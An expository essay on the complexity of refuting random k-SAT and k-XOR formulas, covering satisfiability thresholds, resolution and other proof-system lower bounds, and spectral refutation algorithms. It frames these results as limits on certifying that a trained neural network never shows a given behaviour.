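# Average-case refutation hardness and the limits of certifying that a trained network lacks a property

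## What a certificate of absence is, and how random formulas model the search for one

A certificate of absence is a checkable proof that no input in a stated set makes a given neural network show a stated behaviour. The set might be every image within some small distance of a photograph, or every prompt of a thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The behaviour might be giving a wrong label or disclosing a password. Testing can find such behaviour but can rarely rule it out, so people who must vouch for a network would like a proof. Whether they can get one in reasonable time is a question for complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Complexity theorists have spent decades studying refutation, which is proving that a logical formula has no solution. This problem has the same logical form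 as certifying absence, and much of what they know about its difficulty comes from random formulas.

Suppose two auditors examine the same network. One has searched for a bad input for a month, by hand and with automated attacks, and has found none. The other holds a proof that none exists. The search record concerns the inputs that the auditor tried. The proof concerns the network itself, and it establishes a sentence of this form:

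> For every x in D, the network f does not show behaviour B on x.

Here D is the set of inputs in question, and B must be a condition that a program can check from the network's output, such as "the score for some other label exceeds the score for 'stop sign'". "Does something harmful" does not qualify. If someone later finds a bad input, the record of the search is still true, but the proof must have contained an error. The auditor cannot turn the search into a proof by searching longer, because there are too many inputs to try. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 different prompts of a thousand tokens.

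### Formulas, and the networks that encode them

A literal is a Boolean variable or its negation, and a clause is an OR of literals, such as (a or not b or c). A formula in conjunctive normal form, or CNF, is an AND of clauses. An assignment sets every variable to true or false, and it satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. In k-SAT, each clause has k literals on k different variables, so it is false for exactly one of the 2^k settings of those variables. The clause above is false only when a is false, b is true and c is false. A formula is unsatisfiable if every assignment makes at least one clause false.

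That last sentence has the same logical form as the claim about the network. The network's weights correspond to the formula, its inputs to the assignments, and a bad input to a satisfying assignment. Absence of the property corresponds to the formula having no satisfying assignment.

For some networks the correspondence is exact. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a recipe that turns any 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with n inputs and 4n + 2m + 1 further nodes, whose output counts satisfied clauses. Every node applies the common activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. For a variable a with input z, the network computes two quantities:

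- for the literal a: 2·ReLU(z − 1/2) − 2·ReLU(z − 1)
- for the literal not a: 2·ReLU(1/2 − z) − 2·ReLU(−z)

At z = 1 these equal 1 and 0, and at z = 0 they equal 0 and 1, as they should. The network then adds the three literal values in each clause, caps each sum at 1, and outputs the total of the capped sums. When every input is 0 or 1, this total is the number of satisfied clauses.

An input between 0 and 1 cannot make a literal and its negation both half true, because at most one of the two quantities above is positive for any z. If rounding the input to zeros and ones leaves a clause unsatisfied, all three of its literal values were zero before the rounding. So the largest output over all real inputs is m if the formula is satisfiable and at most m − 1 if it is not. Let B be "the output reaches m". A certificate of absence for this network is then a refutation of the formula, so a method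 that could certify every network could refute every formula.

### Worst cases and typical cases

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is bounded by some fixed power of the input's length, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have a witness, meaning a short string that lets a verifier check the answer quickly, whether or not anyone can find the string quickly. Satisfiability is in NP because a satisfying assignment is its own witness. coNP is the class of problems whose no-answers have witnesses. It includes "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" and "Is this network free of behaviour B?", where the witness for a no-answer is a satisfying assignment in the first case and an input that triggers B in the second.

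Wurm shows that several properties an auditor might care about are coNP-complete for ReLU networks, which makes them as hard as anything in coNP. These include counterfactual fairness and monotonicity, which means that raising a given input never lowers the output. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm decides such properties for all networks. If NP differs from coNP, a stronger assumption, then in any proof system some true claims of absence have no short proof. Both assumptions remain conjectures. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as long considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP itself.

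Completeness results of this kind are about the worst case. They imply that any fast algorithm fails on some networks, but these may only be networks that somebody built to encode a hard formula, and an auditor can fairly object that nobody trains such networks. Average-case complexity addresses this objection by fixing a probability distribution over instances and studying how an algorithm does on most of what the distribution produces. A distribution is needed because hardness makes little sense for a single instance. A programmer could simply write that instance's answer into the algorithm, as Kothari, Mori and colleagues (2017) point out in *Sum of squares lower bounds for refuting any CSP*.

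Random formulas are the distribution theorists understand best, and they model the auditor's problem in a limited sense. They show how hard it can be to prove a "for every x" claim when nobody has designed the instance to be difficult and it has no evident structure to exploit. A network acquires structure in training that a random formula lacks, and a verifier may be able to use it.

### Why almost every dense random formula is unsatisfiable

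A random 3-SAT formula on n variables has m clauses, each drawn independently by choosing three different variables uniformly at random and negating each with probability 1/2. The ratio m/n is the clause density. "With high probability" means with probability tending to one as n grows.

A short calculation shows what happens when the density is large. Fix one assignment. A random clause forbids one of the eight settings of its three variables, so the assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8, and it satisfies all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2^n assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

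2^n × (7/8)^m.

By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least one solution exists is at most this expectation. The expectation shrinks to zero as n grows if 2 × (7/8)^(m/n) is below 1, which happens when m/n exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. This argument, called the first-moment method, works for every k with 1 − 2^(−k) in place of 7/8.

The true threshold is lower than 5.19. At density 5, a formula with 1,000 variables has about 10^11 solutions on average, yet almost every such formula has none, because a few very rare formulas with enormous numbers of solutions pull the average up. Many groups found the 5.19 bound independently from 1983 on, and later work lowered it, as Díaz and colleagues (2008) recount in *A new upper bound for 3-SAT*. Their own bound was 4.4898. Vorobyev (2026) has since proved a bound of 4.268 in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability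 threshold*, with a proof checked by the software Lean. A method from statistical physics predicts a threshold of about 4.267. The best lower bound is still only 3.52.

For each k, the existence of a single satisfiability threshold that stays fixed as n grows was proved only in 2026. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, credits the proof first to Carenini and then, shortly afterwards, to an internal OpenAI model.

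### What a refuter has to do

None of this refutes any particular formula. With 1,000 variables and 10,000 random clauses, the calculation above puts the chance that a solution exists below 10^−278, but that probability describes the random process that generates formulas and can be computed before any formula is drawn. *Truth vs Proof* (Barak, 2012) makes the same distinction. A counting argument easily shows that a random 3-SAT formula with 1000n clauses will not be close to satisfiable, but whether an efficient algorithm can certify this for a given formula is a separate question.

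Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer (2015), in *How to refute a random CSP*, set out two requirements for a refutation algorithm, which answers "unsatisfiable" or gives up.

- **Soundness:** it never answers "unsatisfiable" on a satisfiable formula, wherever the formula came from.
- **Success:** it gives up on only a vanishing fraction of random formulas at the stated density.

A sound refutation algorithm never calls a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, but it only has to succeed with some probability on random formulas. A program that always prints "unsatisfiable" is therefore unsound, even though it would almost never be wrong on random formulas above the threshold. If someone secretly chooses an assignment and builds a formula from random clauses that it satisfies, the program will wrongly call that formula unsatisfiable. An auditor who passes every network because nearly all networks of its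 kind are clean makes the same mistake, and will pass one with a deliberately built backdoor. This is why Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006), in *Average-Case Complexity*, require an errorless algorithm above the threshold. Below it, the issue hardly arises because anyone can check a proposed solution by plugging it in.

A program that always gives up is sound and useless. Trying all 2^n assignments meets both demands, but not in any reasonable time.

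For very dense formulas, a simple method meets both demands quickly. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe it for general k. For k = 3, the algorithm picks a variable x and uses only the clauses that contain x or "not x". If x is false, every clause with the literal x shrinks to its other two literals; if x is true, the same happens to every clause with "not x". Each case leaves a random 2-SAT formula with about 3m/(2n) clauses. Random 2-SAT formulas are unsatisfiable with high probability above density 1, and 2-SAT is solvable in polynomial time. So once m exceeds about two thirds of n², the algorithm can usually show quickly that both cases are impossible. Because x must be true or false, an "unsatisfiable" answer reached this way is correct for any formula.

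The algorithm can prove a weaker or a stronger claim. A k-SAT formula is a constraint satisfaction problem (CSP), a set of variables with constraints on a few variables each. The value of a CSP is the largest fraction of its constraints that can hold at once, so a formula is satisfiable exactly when its value is 1. Weak refutation proves that the value is below 1, meaning that every assignment violates at least one constraint. Strong refutation proves that every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the constraints, however large the formula. (Allen and colleagues use "strong" only for a proof that comes close to the true value.) In Wurm's network, weak refutation corresponds to proving that the output never reaches m, and strong refutation to proving that it never exceeds, say, 0.99m.

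A random 3-SAT formula of large constant density has a value only slightly above 7/8. The value cannot be below 7/8, because a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, so some assignment does at least that well. Theorists therefore know nearly the exact value of almost every such formula, but they lack a fast way to prove it for a given formula.

The distinction between weak and strong refutation matters even more for k-XOR, where each constraint is a parity equation such as "an odd number of a, b and c are true". Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, quickly shows when a system of parity equations has no exact solution. It helps little in proving that no assignment satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, even though the best assignment for many random equations satisfies only about half.

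### Three landmarks for random 3-SAT

As the number of clauses grows, contradictions multiply and refutation gets easier. The table lists the key clause counts for 3-SAT and the density each implies for a formula with a million variables. The entries for n^1.4 and n^1.5 leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Clauses m | Density at n = 1,000,000 | What holds for most random formulas |
|---|---|---|
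| about 4.27n | 4.27 | No satisfying assignment exists |
| about n^1.4 | 250 | A short witness of unsatisfiability exists |
| about n^1.5 | 1,000 | A polynomial-time algorithm finds a refutation |

The n^1.4 entry comes from Feige, Kim and Ofek (2006). They showed that there is a short string from which a verifier can confirm that the formula is unsatisfiable, but they gave no efficient way to find it. Guruswami, Kothari and Manohar (2021) add in *Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation* that such a string proves only that the formula's value is slightly below 1, by a margin that vanishes as n grows. The algorithms at n^1.5 use eigenvalues of matrices built from the formula, and strong refutation is also possible there.

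Tzameret (2013), in *Sparser Random 3SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem*, describes the last two rows in terms of complexity classes. A polynomial-time refuter for sparse enough formulas would amount to "P = coNP in the average-case", and short witnesses alone would amount to "NP = coNP in the average-case". An auditor with such a refuter could produce a certificate, whereas short witnesses alone would only let the auditor check one that somebody else supplies.

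At densities between the first and last rows, almost every formula is unsatisfiable, but nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm that proves it. At a million variables, the upper density is more than two hundred times the lower one, and this ratio grows with the square root of n. The exponent at the upper end has not changed for many years. *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density* (Chan and Xu, 2026) still gives a density of about n^0.5 as the point from which polynomial-time strong refutation works for ordinary 3-SAT. Kothari and colleagues know of no heuristic that efficiently refutes random 3-SAT even at density n^0.49.

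Slower algorithms exist inside the range. *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (Yu, 2026) describes a trade-off in which strong refutation takes time exp(n^δ), where δ is less than 1 and depends on the number of clauses. This is faster than trying all assignments but much slower than polynomial time.

Two papers of October 2026, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, gave algorithms that count the solutions of every 3-SAT formula, random or not, in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. This disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs time 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero. An exact count of zero is a refutation, so these algorithms refute every unsatisfiable formula and never a satisfiable one.

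They are no use to an auditor, however. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's method becomes faster than the best earlier algorithms for general 3-SAT only beyond about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, trace the constants in OpenAI's proof and find that, at bounded density, it does not guarantee any improvement over trying every assignment for formulas small enough to write down.

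The open question is therefore whether any polynomial-time algorithm can strongly refute most random 3-SAT formulas at large constant density. Feige's hypothesis is that none can. Most of the evidence for this is proofs that particular families of methods fail. Li, Ren and Zhong (2026) note in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* that the strongest of these results do not establish a lower bound for polynomial-time algorithms in general.

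## Refuting by logical deduction: resolution and why its proofs are long

Resolution is a proof system for CNF formulas with a single rule, which derives (A or B) from (A or x) and (B or not x), where A and B are any ORs of literals. The rule is sound because an assignment that satisfies both clauses makes either x or not x false, so it must satisfy A or B. A resolution refutation is a list of clauses ending in the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. Each clause in the list is either a clause of the formula or follows by the rule from two earlier ones. The size of the refutation is the number of clauses in the list.

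Four clauses on two variables are enough for an example:

1. (a or b)
2. (a or not b)
3. (not a or b)
4. (not a or not b)

Resolving clauses 1 and 2 on b gives the clause a, and resolving clauses 3 and 4 on b gives "not a". Resolving these two on a gives the empty clause, so the formula is unsatisfiable. This refutation has seven lines. Anyone can check a refutation line by line, so it is the kind of certificate an auditor wants, but for random formulas of constant density, refutations are exponentially long.

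### How a solver's search becomes a proof

Proof length matters in practice because SAT solvers, the standard programs for satisfiability, produce resolution refutations even when the user doesn't request them. The classic design is DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It picks a variable, tries one value and then the other, and backtracks whenever the values chosen so far make a clause false. On the formula above, the solver might first set a to false. Setting b to false then falsifies clause 1, and setting b to true falsifies clause 2. With a set to true, clauses 3 and 4 fail in the same way, so the search ends.

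To turn this search tree into a refutation, we write at the end of each branch the clause that became false there, then work upwards. Wherever the solver branched on a variable, we resolve the two clauses below on that variable or, if one of them does not contain it, copy that one up. The clause at each point of the tree is false under the values chosen on the way there. At the root the solver has not chosen any values, so the clause there must be the empty one, which is the only clause that is false without any values chosen. In the example this produces the seven lines given earlier. Beame's *Proof Complexity and Its Applications* gives the construction in both directions, so DPLL searches and tree-shaped refutations, which use each derived clause only once, are equivalent as proof systems.

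Most current solvers add clause learning. After a dead end, the solver works out which choices caused the conflict and adds a clause that forbids that combination. Beame shows that each learned clause follows from the existing ones in at most as many resolution steps as there are variables currently set. The whole run is therefore still a resolution refutation, but it can use a derived clause many times. Some formulas have short resolution refutations but only exponentially long tree-shaped ones, which must derive a clause again each time they use it.

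So if every resolution refutation of a formula is long, every solver of these types is slow on it. A better rule for choosing the next variable cannot help, because the bound holds however the variables are chosen.

### Why random formulas need long refutations

Haken proved the first superpolynomial lower bound for unrestricted resolution in 1985, using a formula stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. Like the worst cases in the previous section, that formula was designed. Chvátal and Szemerédi (1988) proved an exponential lower bound for random formulas. For every k ≥ 3 and every fixed density above the satisfiability threshold, there is a constant κ > 0 such that, with high probability, every resolution refutation of a random k-CNF on n variables has size at least 2^(κn).

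Ben-Sasson and Wigderson later found a simpler way to prove such bounds. The width of a clause is the number of literals in it, and the width of a refutation is the width of its widest clause. They first show that every refutation of the formula contains a wide clause, and then that every refutation of such a formula is long. The outline below follows Beame and takes k = 3.

The argument begins with a counting fact about random clauses. Take s clauses and a set of (1 + c)s variables, where c is a small positive constant. The chance that the clauses use only those variables is at most ((1 + c)s/n)^(3s). Multiplying by the number of ways to choose the clauses and the variables gives a bound of

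(b × Δ × (s/n)^(1−c))^s,

where Δ is the clause density and b depends only on c. This is less than 2^(−s) as long as s is at most some r, and for constant density r is a constant fraction of n. Summing over s, with a little extra care for the smallest sets, shows that with high probability every set of s ≤ r clauses touches more than (1 + c)s variables. Theorists call this property expansion.

Expansion makes any r clauses of the formula satisfiable, so the contradiction only appears in larger sets. By Hall's theorem, if every group of clauses contains at least as many variables as clauses, we can assign each clause a variable of its own. Setting each of these variables to satisfy its clause then satisfies the whole set.

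For each clause D in a given refutation, let μ(D) be the smallest number of original clauses that together imply D. For an original clause, μ is 1. For the empty clause, μ is more than r, because any r or fewer original clauses are satisfiable and so cannot imply a contradiction. If D is derived from two earlier clauses, μ(D) is at most the sum of their values. We can therefore walk backwards from the empty clause, always moving to the parent with the larger μ, and each step at most halves the value. Since μ starts above r and falls to 1 at an original clause, the walk must reach a clause D with μ(D) between r/2 and r.

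This clause must be wide. Let S be a smallest set of original clauses that implies D, and set every literal of D to false. This fixes one variable per literal of D and makes S unsatisfiable, since S implies D. No clause of S is superfluous, and another matching argument shows that an unsatisfiable set without superfluous clauses has fewer variables than clauses. S therefore has fewer than |S| unset variables. By expansion, S has at least (1 + c)|S| variables in total, so D has more than c|S| literals, which is at least cr/2. At constant density, every refutation therefore contains a clause whose width is a constant fraction of n.

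To get from width to size, suppose a refutation has S lines, and call a clause wide if it has at least W literals. There are only 2n literals, so some literal occurs in at least a W/(2n) fraction of the wide clauses. Setting that literal to true satisfies those clauses and removes them. Repeating this about (2n/W) × ln S times removes every wide clause, but what remains refutes only the formula with those literals fixed.

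To undo a choice, put the fixed literal z back. This adds at most "not z" to each clause, so the refutation under "z is true" turns into a derivation of the clause "not z" that is at most one literal wider. Resolving "not z" against the original clauses then leaves a formula with one variable fewer, to which the same argument applies. With W near √(2n ln S), the number of rounds is also about W, and any refutation of size S therefore yields one whose width is at most of order √(n ln S) plus the initial width. Turned around, this is the bound

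size ≥ exp(Ω((proof width − initial width)² / n)).

Here Ω omits a constant factor. Random 3-CNFs have initial width 3. At constant density, their proof width is proportional to n, so their proof size is exponential in n.

The constant in the exponent is very small. At density 5, the constants in this proof give a bound of roughly exp(n/85,000,000), which is trivial for a formula with a million variables. The theorem describes how proof size grows with n, and the evidence that formulas of ordinary size are hard for these solvers comes from experiments. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF Formulas* (Beame, Karp and colleagues, 1998) reports several such studies of random 3-CNFs, in which DPLL's running time is low below the satisfiability threshold, jumps at it and falls quickly above it.

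### What happens as the density grows

That drop raised the possibility that random formulas are hard only near the threshold. Chvátal and Szemerédi's argument could not rule this out, because their constant κ shrinks so fast with density that the bound becomes trivial at a density around the fourth root of log n. Beame and colleagues found that the decline is gradual, proving that random 3-CNFs at density Δ need resolution refutations of size about 2^(n/Δ^4). Ben-Sasson's width bounds later improved this to about 2^(n/Δ^2).

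In the other direction, Beame and colleagues analysed an algorithm that extends the branching method for very dense formulas from the previous section. It tries all 2^t settings of the first t variables, where t is a constant times n²/m, so that each setting leaves a random 2-SAT formula dense enough to refute quickly. The search takes about 2^(n²/m) steps, which is polynomial once m reaches n²/log n.

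The table combines the two results for random 3-SAT. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and arbitrarily small losses in the exponents.

| Clauses m | Every resolution refutation has size at least | Some resolution refutation has size at most |
|---|---|---|
| constant × n | 2^n | 2^n |
| n^1.2 | 2^(n^0.6) | 2^(n^0.8) |
| n^1.4 | 2^(n^0.2) | 2^(n^0.6) |
| n^1.5 | no superpolynomial bound | 2^(n^0.5) |
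| n²/log n | no superpolynomial bound | polynomial |

For random 3-SAT, resolution refutations stay superpolynomial in size up to n^(1.5−δ) clauses for every δ > 0, and for general k up to n^(k/2−δ). The lower bound stops there because it depends on the square of the proof width divided by n. The width is about n/Δ, so this quantity is about n/Δ², which falls to about 1 as Δ approaches √n. The relation between width and size cannot be sharpened much. Beame describes a formula with N variables, a variant of the statement that every finite ordering has a smallest element, which has polynomial-size refutations even though every refutation contains a clause of about √N literals. Between n^1.5 and n²/log n clauses, these results leave the size of the shortest resolution refutations open. For tree-shaped refutations the lower bound is about 2^(n/Δ), which nearly matches the running time of the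 branching algorithm, so plain DPLL cannot do much better than that on random 3-SAT.

### One proof system at a time

These theorems do not depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture, but they apply only to a particular proof system. An algorithm that reasons in some other way may be fast on the same formulas.

Tseitin formulas are the standard example. They have a variable for each edge of a graph and an equation for each vertex that requires the sum of its edges to be even or odd. The number of vertices with odd sums is chosen to be odd. Adding all the equations counts every edge twice, so the left side is even and the right side is odd. Gaussian elimination finds this contradiction immediately, but if the equations are written as clauses and the graph is a good expander, every resolution refutation has exponential size. Li and colleagues also list Gaussian elimination as an efficient way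 to refute random 3-XOR with 2n or more equations.

A bound that covered every proof system at once would prove NP ≠ coNP, so proof complexity theorists instead take stronger and stronger systems and try to show that each one fails. Such a bound would also apply to every correct satisfiability algorithm because, as Beame points out, the transcript of a run that ends in "unsatisfiable" counts as a proof. Random CNFs are popular test cases, and *Searching for Falsified Clause in Random (log n)-CNFs* (2025) describes them as candidates for being hard in all proof systems.

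### Algebra and linear inequalities

Polynomial calculus replaces clauses with polynomials. The clause (x or not y or z) becomes (1 − x) × y × (1 − z), which is zero exactly when the clause is true, and the equation x² − x = 0 restricts each variable to 0 or 1. A refutation takes linear combinations of polynomials already derived and multiplies them by variables until it derives the constant 1, which gives the contradiction 1 = 0. Degree plays the role that width plays in resolution. Linear algebra can find a refutation of degree d in time about n^d, where n is the number of variables.

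Polynomial calculus over the field with two elements can carry out Gaussian elimination, so it refutes Tseitin formulas easily, but it does poorly on random 3-SAT. Ben-Sasson and Impagliazzo, and then Alekhnovich and Razborov over all fields, used expansion to show that random k-CNFs of constant density need degree proportional to n. Conneryd (2026), in *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates*, found nearly the exact degree for wider clauses. If k grows with n, but no faster than log n, a random k-CNF with n × 2^k clauses needs degree more than n/2 − 4n/√k over every field. His proof constructs a linear map that sends every polynomial derivable in lower degree to 0 but sends 1 to 1, so 1 cannot be derived in lower degree. He defines the map by attaching to each monomial a small set of clauses, which expansion guarantees is satisfiable.

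Cutting planes is a proof system for linear inequalities with integer coefficients. The clause (x or not y) becomes x + (1 − y) ≥ 1, and a proof may add inequalities together, or divide one by a whole number and round. Several groups have proved since 2017 that random CNFs are hard for cutting planes, but only when the clauses have width of order log n. The question was still open for constant width, and so for 3-SAT, in April 2026, when *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (2026) explained the obstacle. The known hardness proofs turn a short refutation into a way for two people, each seeing half of an assignment, to find a clause it falsifies while exchanging few bits. At constant width, two people who may make random choices can do this with few bits anyway. A hardness proof for 3-SAT would therefore need a method that distinguishes randomized communication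 from deterministic communication.

### Deeper formulas and parities

Frege systems are the proof systems of logic textbooks, and their lines can be any Boolean formulas. In bounded-depth Frege, the lines may alternate between AND and OR only a fixed number of times. Researchers have proved strong lower bounds on the length of bounded-depth Frege proofs for specially designed formulas. Their method fixes most of the variables at random, which greatly simplifies shallow formulas.

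Much of the work on random CNFs concerns Res(k), a system slightly stronger than resolution in which each line is an OR of ANDs of up to k literals. Sofronova and Sokolov (2025), in *A Lower Bound for k-DNF Resolution on Random CNF Formulas via Expansion*, again used expansion to show that random CNFs are hard to refute in Res(k).

The random-fixing technique fails once lines can contain parities, because a parity with most of its variables fixed is still a parity. The simplest system of this kind is resolution over parities, whose lines are ORs of parity equations, such as "a + b + c is odd, or a + d is even". In 2025, *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Size of ResLin Proofs* still described proving a superpolynomial lower bound for the unrestricted system as a challenge. All the earlier exponential bounds applied only to proofs with limits on either their depth or how they could reuse parities.

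*An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (Braun, 2026) removed both restrictions. In its version of the pigeonhole formula, a binary label specifies each pigeon's hole. With n = 2^ℓ holes and ℓ at least 32, every refutation has more than exp(n/(32768ℓ²)) lines. Braun had substantial help from Claude and GPT models, and the main results have been checked in Lean.

Weeks later, Pang (2026) generalized the idea, also with AI help, in *A Degree–Size Relation for Resolution over Polynomials*. If refuting a constant-width CNF in polynomial calculus over the two-element field takes degree D, every refutation in resolution over parities has size at least exp(Ω(D²/n)). This bound has the same form as the one relating width and size in resolution. Combined with the earlier degree bounds, it implies that random 3-SAT at constant density needs exponentially long proofs in resolution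 over parities too.

A line that is an OR of many equations would need a high-degree polynomial to express exactly, so Pang replaces it with a low-degree approximation that is wrong on some assignments. If the refutation is short, there are few enough errors that a single polynomial f can cancel them all, in the sense that f times any error has a low-degree derivation. The polynomial f is also chosen so that it has no low-degree derivation itself. Multiplying every line of the refutation by f then gives a valid low-degree derivation whose last line is f times 1, which contradicts the choice of f.

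The method also works when the lines contain polynomial equations of higher degree, though the bound weakens as the degree rises. The bound remains superpolynomial up to degree ε log n for a small constant ε, which extends the bounds for Res(k) to k = ε log n.

Conneryd used a further version of the method to show that random k-CNFs with slowly growing k require refutations of size exp(Ω(√k × log n)) in depth-2 Frege with gates that count modulo a prime. Extending this method one level deeper would require a degree lower bound within o(n/log n) of n/2, but he shows that these random formulas have refutations of lower degree. Proving lower bounds for such systems at every constant depth is still an open problem.

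TC0-Frege, a proof system that can count exactly, has short refutations at densities where resolution does not. Its proof lines have constant depth and can use gates that test whether at least a given number of inputs are true. In *On Sparser Random 3SAT Refutation Algorithms and Feasible Interpolation* (2013), Tzameret reports that TC0-Frege has polynomial-size proofs of the correctness of the Feige–Kim–Ofek witnesses for random 3-SAT with about n^1.4 clauses.

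These witnesses use small groups containing an even number of clauses, in which each variable occurs an even number of times but the number of negated literals is odd. No assignment can give every clause in such a group an odd number of true literals, so if there are many groups, many clauses must have an even number of true literals. An eigenvalue bound in the witness implies that a satisfying assignment could leave only a few such clauses, and this contradiction refutes the formula. Resolution refutations at this density need size about 2^(n^0.2). The fastest method Tzameret cites for finding a refutation there takes time 2^(O(n^0.2 log n)).

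## Refuting with eigenvalues: the spectral method step by step

The branching algorithm from the previous section needs about n²/log n clauses to refute random 3-SAT in polynomial time, while spectral algorithms, which use eigenvalues, need only about n^1.5. The spectral method is easiest to follow for random 4-XOR.

### Random 4-XOR as a matrix

With truth values written as +1 and −1, a parity equation on four variables becomes a statement about a product:

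x_i · x_j · x_k · x_l = b, where b is +1 or −1.

A random instance has m such constraints. Each uses four different variables in random order and a sign b chosen by a fair coin. For a given assignment, the quantity b·x_i·x_j·x_k·x_l is +1 if the constraint holds and −1 if it fails. The fraction of constraints that hold is therefore

1/2 + (1/2m) × (sum of b·x_i·x_j·x_k·x_l over all constraints).

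The second term is the assignment's advantage over one half. A strong refutation needs an upper bound on this advantage that holds for all 2^n assignments.

To write the sum above as a quadratic form, we build a symmetric matrix A with n² rows and n² columns, one for each ordered pair of variables. For each constraint, we add b/2 to the entry in row (i, j) and column (k, l) and to its mirror-image entry. If y is the vector with n² entries whose entry at (i, j) is x_i·x_j, then yᵀAy equals the sum.

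For any symmetric matrix, yᵀAy is at most λ times the squared length of y, where λ is the largest eigenvalue. Every entry of y is +1 or −1, so its squared length is n² whatever the assignment. Hence, for every assignment,

advantage ≤ n²λ / (2m).

The algorithm computes λ, rounds it up slightly to be safe, and reports this bound. The inequality holds for every formula, random or not, so the algorithm is sound. If a hidden assignment satisfied all the constraints, λ would be at least m/n², and the reported bound would not be useful. An auditor can check the result without trusting the eigenvalue software. As Allen and colleagues note, the matrix λI − A (with I the identity matrix) factors as MᵀM, and multiplying Mᵀ by M confirms the bound.

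Randomness matters only for success, because λ has to be small. A is a sum of m independent random matrices with mean zero, each with largest eigenvalue 1/2. The matrix Bernstein inequality, a standard tail bound for such sums, gives

P(λ ≥ s) ≤ n² × exp(−(s²/2) / (σ² + s/6)),

where σ² measures the variance and is about m/(2n²) here. Take s = 2√(m ln n)/n. When m is much larger than n² ln n, the s/6 term hardly matters, the exponent is close to −4 ln n, and the failure probability is about 1/n². Putting s in place of λ gives

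certified advantage ≤ √(n² ln n / m),

with constant 1 and the natural logarithm.

For n = 100 and m = 1,000,000, this comes to 0.215. With probability about 99.9 per cent, the algorithm certifies that no assignment satisfies more than 71.5 per cent of the constraints. The Bernstein bound of 43 on λ is loose, because the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix with this many entries per row is usually near 2σ, or about 14, which would certify a limit of 57 per cent. If there were a hidden assignment that satisfied every constraint, λ would be at least 100.

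For n = 100 variables, the spectral bound only drops below the trivial advantage of 1/2 once the number of constraints, m, exceeds 4n² ln n, or about 184,000. The instances become unsatisfiable far earlier. Each constraint halves the expected number of solutions, so with 110 constraints the chance that any solution exists is below 0.1 per cent. With 200 constraints, almost certainly no assignment satisfies even 90 per cent of them.

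For other even k, the rows and columns correspond to groups of k/2 variables, and the advantage is of order √(n^(k/2) log n / m). This gives the spectral threshold of about n^(k/2) constraints.

### The extra step for odd k

Three variables do not split into two equal halves, so the obvious matrix for 3-XOR has n rows for one variable and n² columns for the other two. Each row has about m/n nonzero entries, so the matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of about √(m/n), and the certified advantage is about n/√m. This is useless until m reaches n². For general odd k, an uneven split like this needs about n^((k+1)/2) constraints, which is √n times too many.

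Allen and colleagues save that factor by multiplying constraints together in pairs, essentially as Barak and Moitra had done shortly before. Sort the constraints by their last variable. For each variable x_i, let W_i be the sum of b·x_j·x_k over the constraints that end in x_i. The total to be bounded is the sum of x_i·W_i, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most

√n × √(W_1² + … + W_n²).

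Each W_i² is a sum over pairs of constraints that end in x_i, and each pair contributes a term b·b′·x_j·x_k·x_j′·x_k′. So the squares together form a 4-XOR instance with about m²/n constraints, which fits into an n² by n² matrix.

The largest eigenvalue depends on how this matrix is laid out. If the row is (j, k) and the column is (j′, k′), all the constraints that end in the same x_i form a block with an eigenvalue of about m/n, and the method again needs n² constraints. Allen and colleagues instead use (j, j′) for the row and (k, k′) for the column, so each index takes one variable from each of the two original constraints. This breaks up the blocks and lowers the largest eigenvalue to about m/n^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. The sum of the squares is then at most n² × m/n^1.5 = m√n. (Pairing each constraint with itself adds exactly m in total, which is smaller.) The original sum is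 therefore at most about n^(3/4)√m, and the advantage is about n^(3/4)/√m, which is small once m is well above n^1.5.

Each sign b now affects many entries, so the matrix Bernstein inequality does not apply directly. The proof instead bounds the trace of a high power of the matrix. This trace is a sum over closed walks through the matrix, and averaging over the random signs cancels every walk that uses some constraint an odd number of times. Most of the proof consists of counting the remaining walks.

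### From XOR to SAT

A refutation of 3-SAT needs seven such bounds, most of them easy. For a given assignment and clause, let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be +1 for true literals and −1 for false ones. The clause fails exactly when (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)/8 equals 1; otherwise this product is 0. Expanding the product and averaging over all clauses shows that the fraction of satisfied clauses is

7/8 + 1/8 × average of (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ − z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃).

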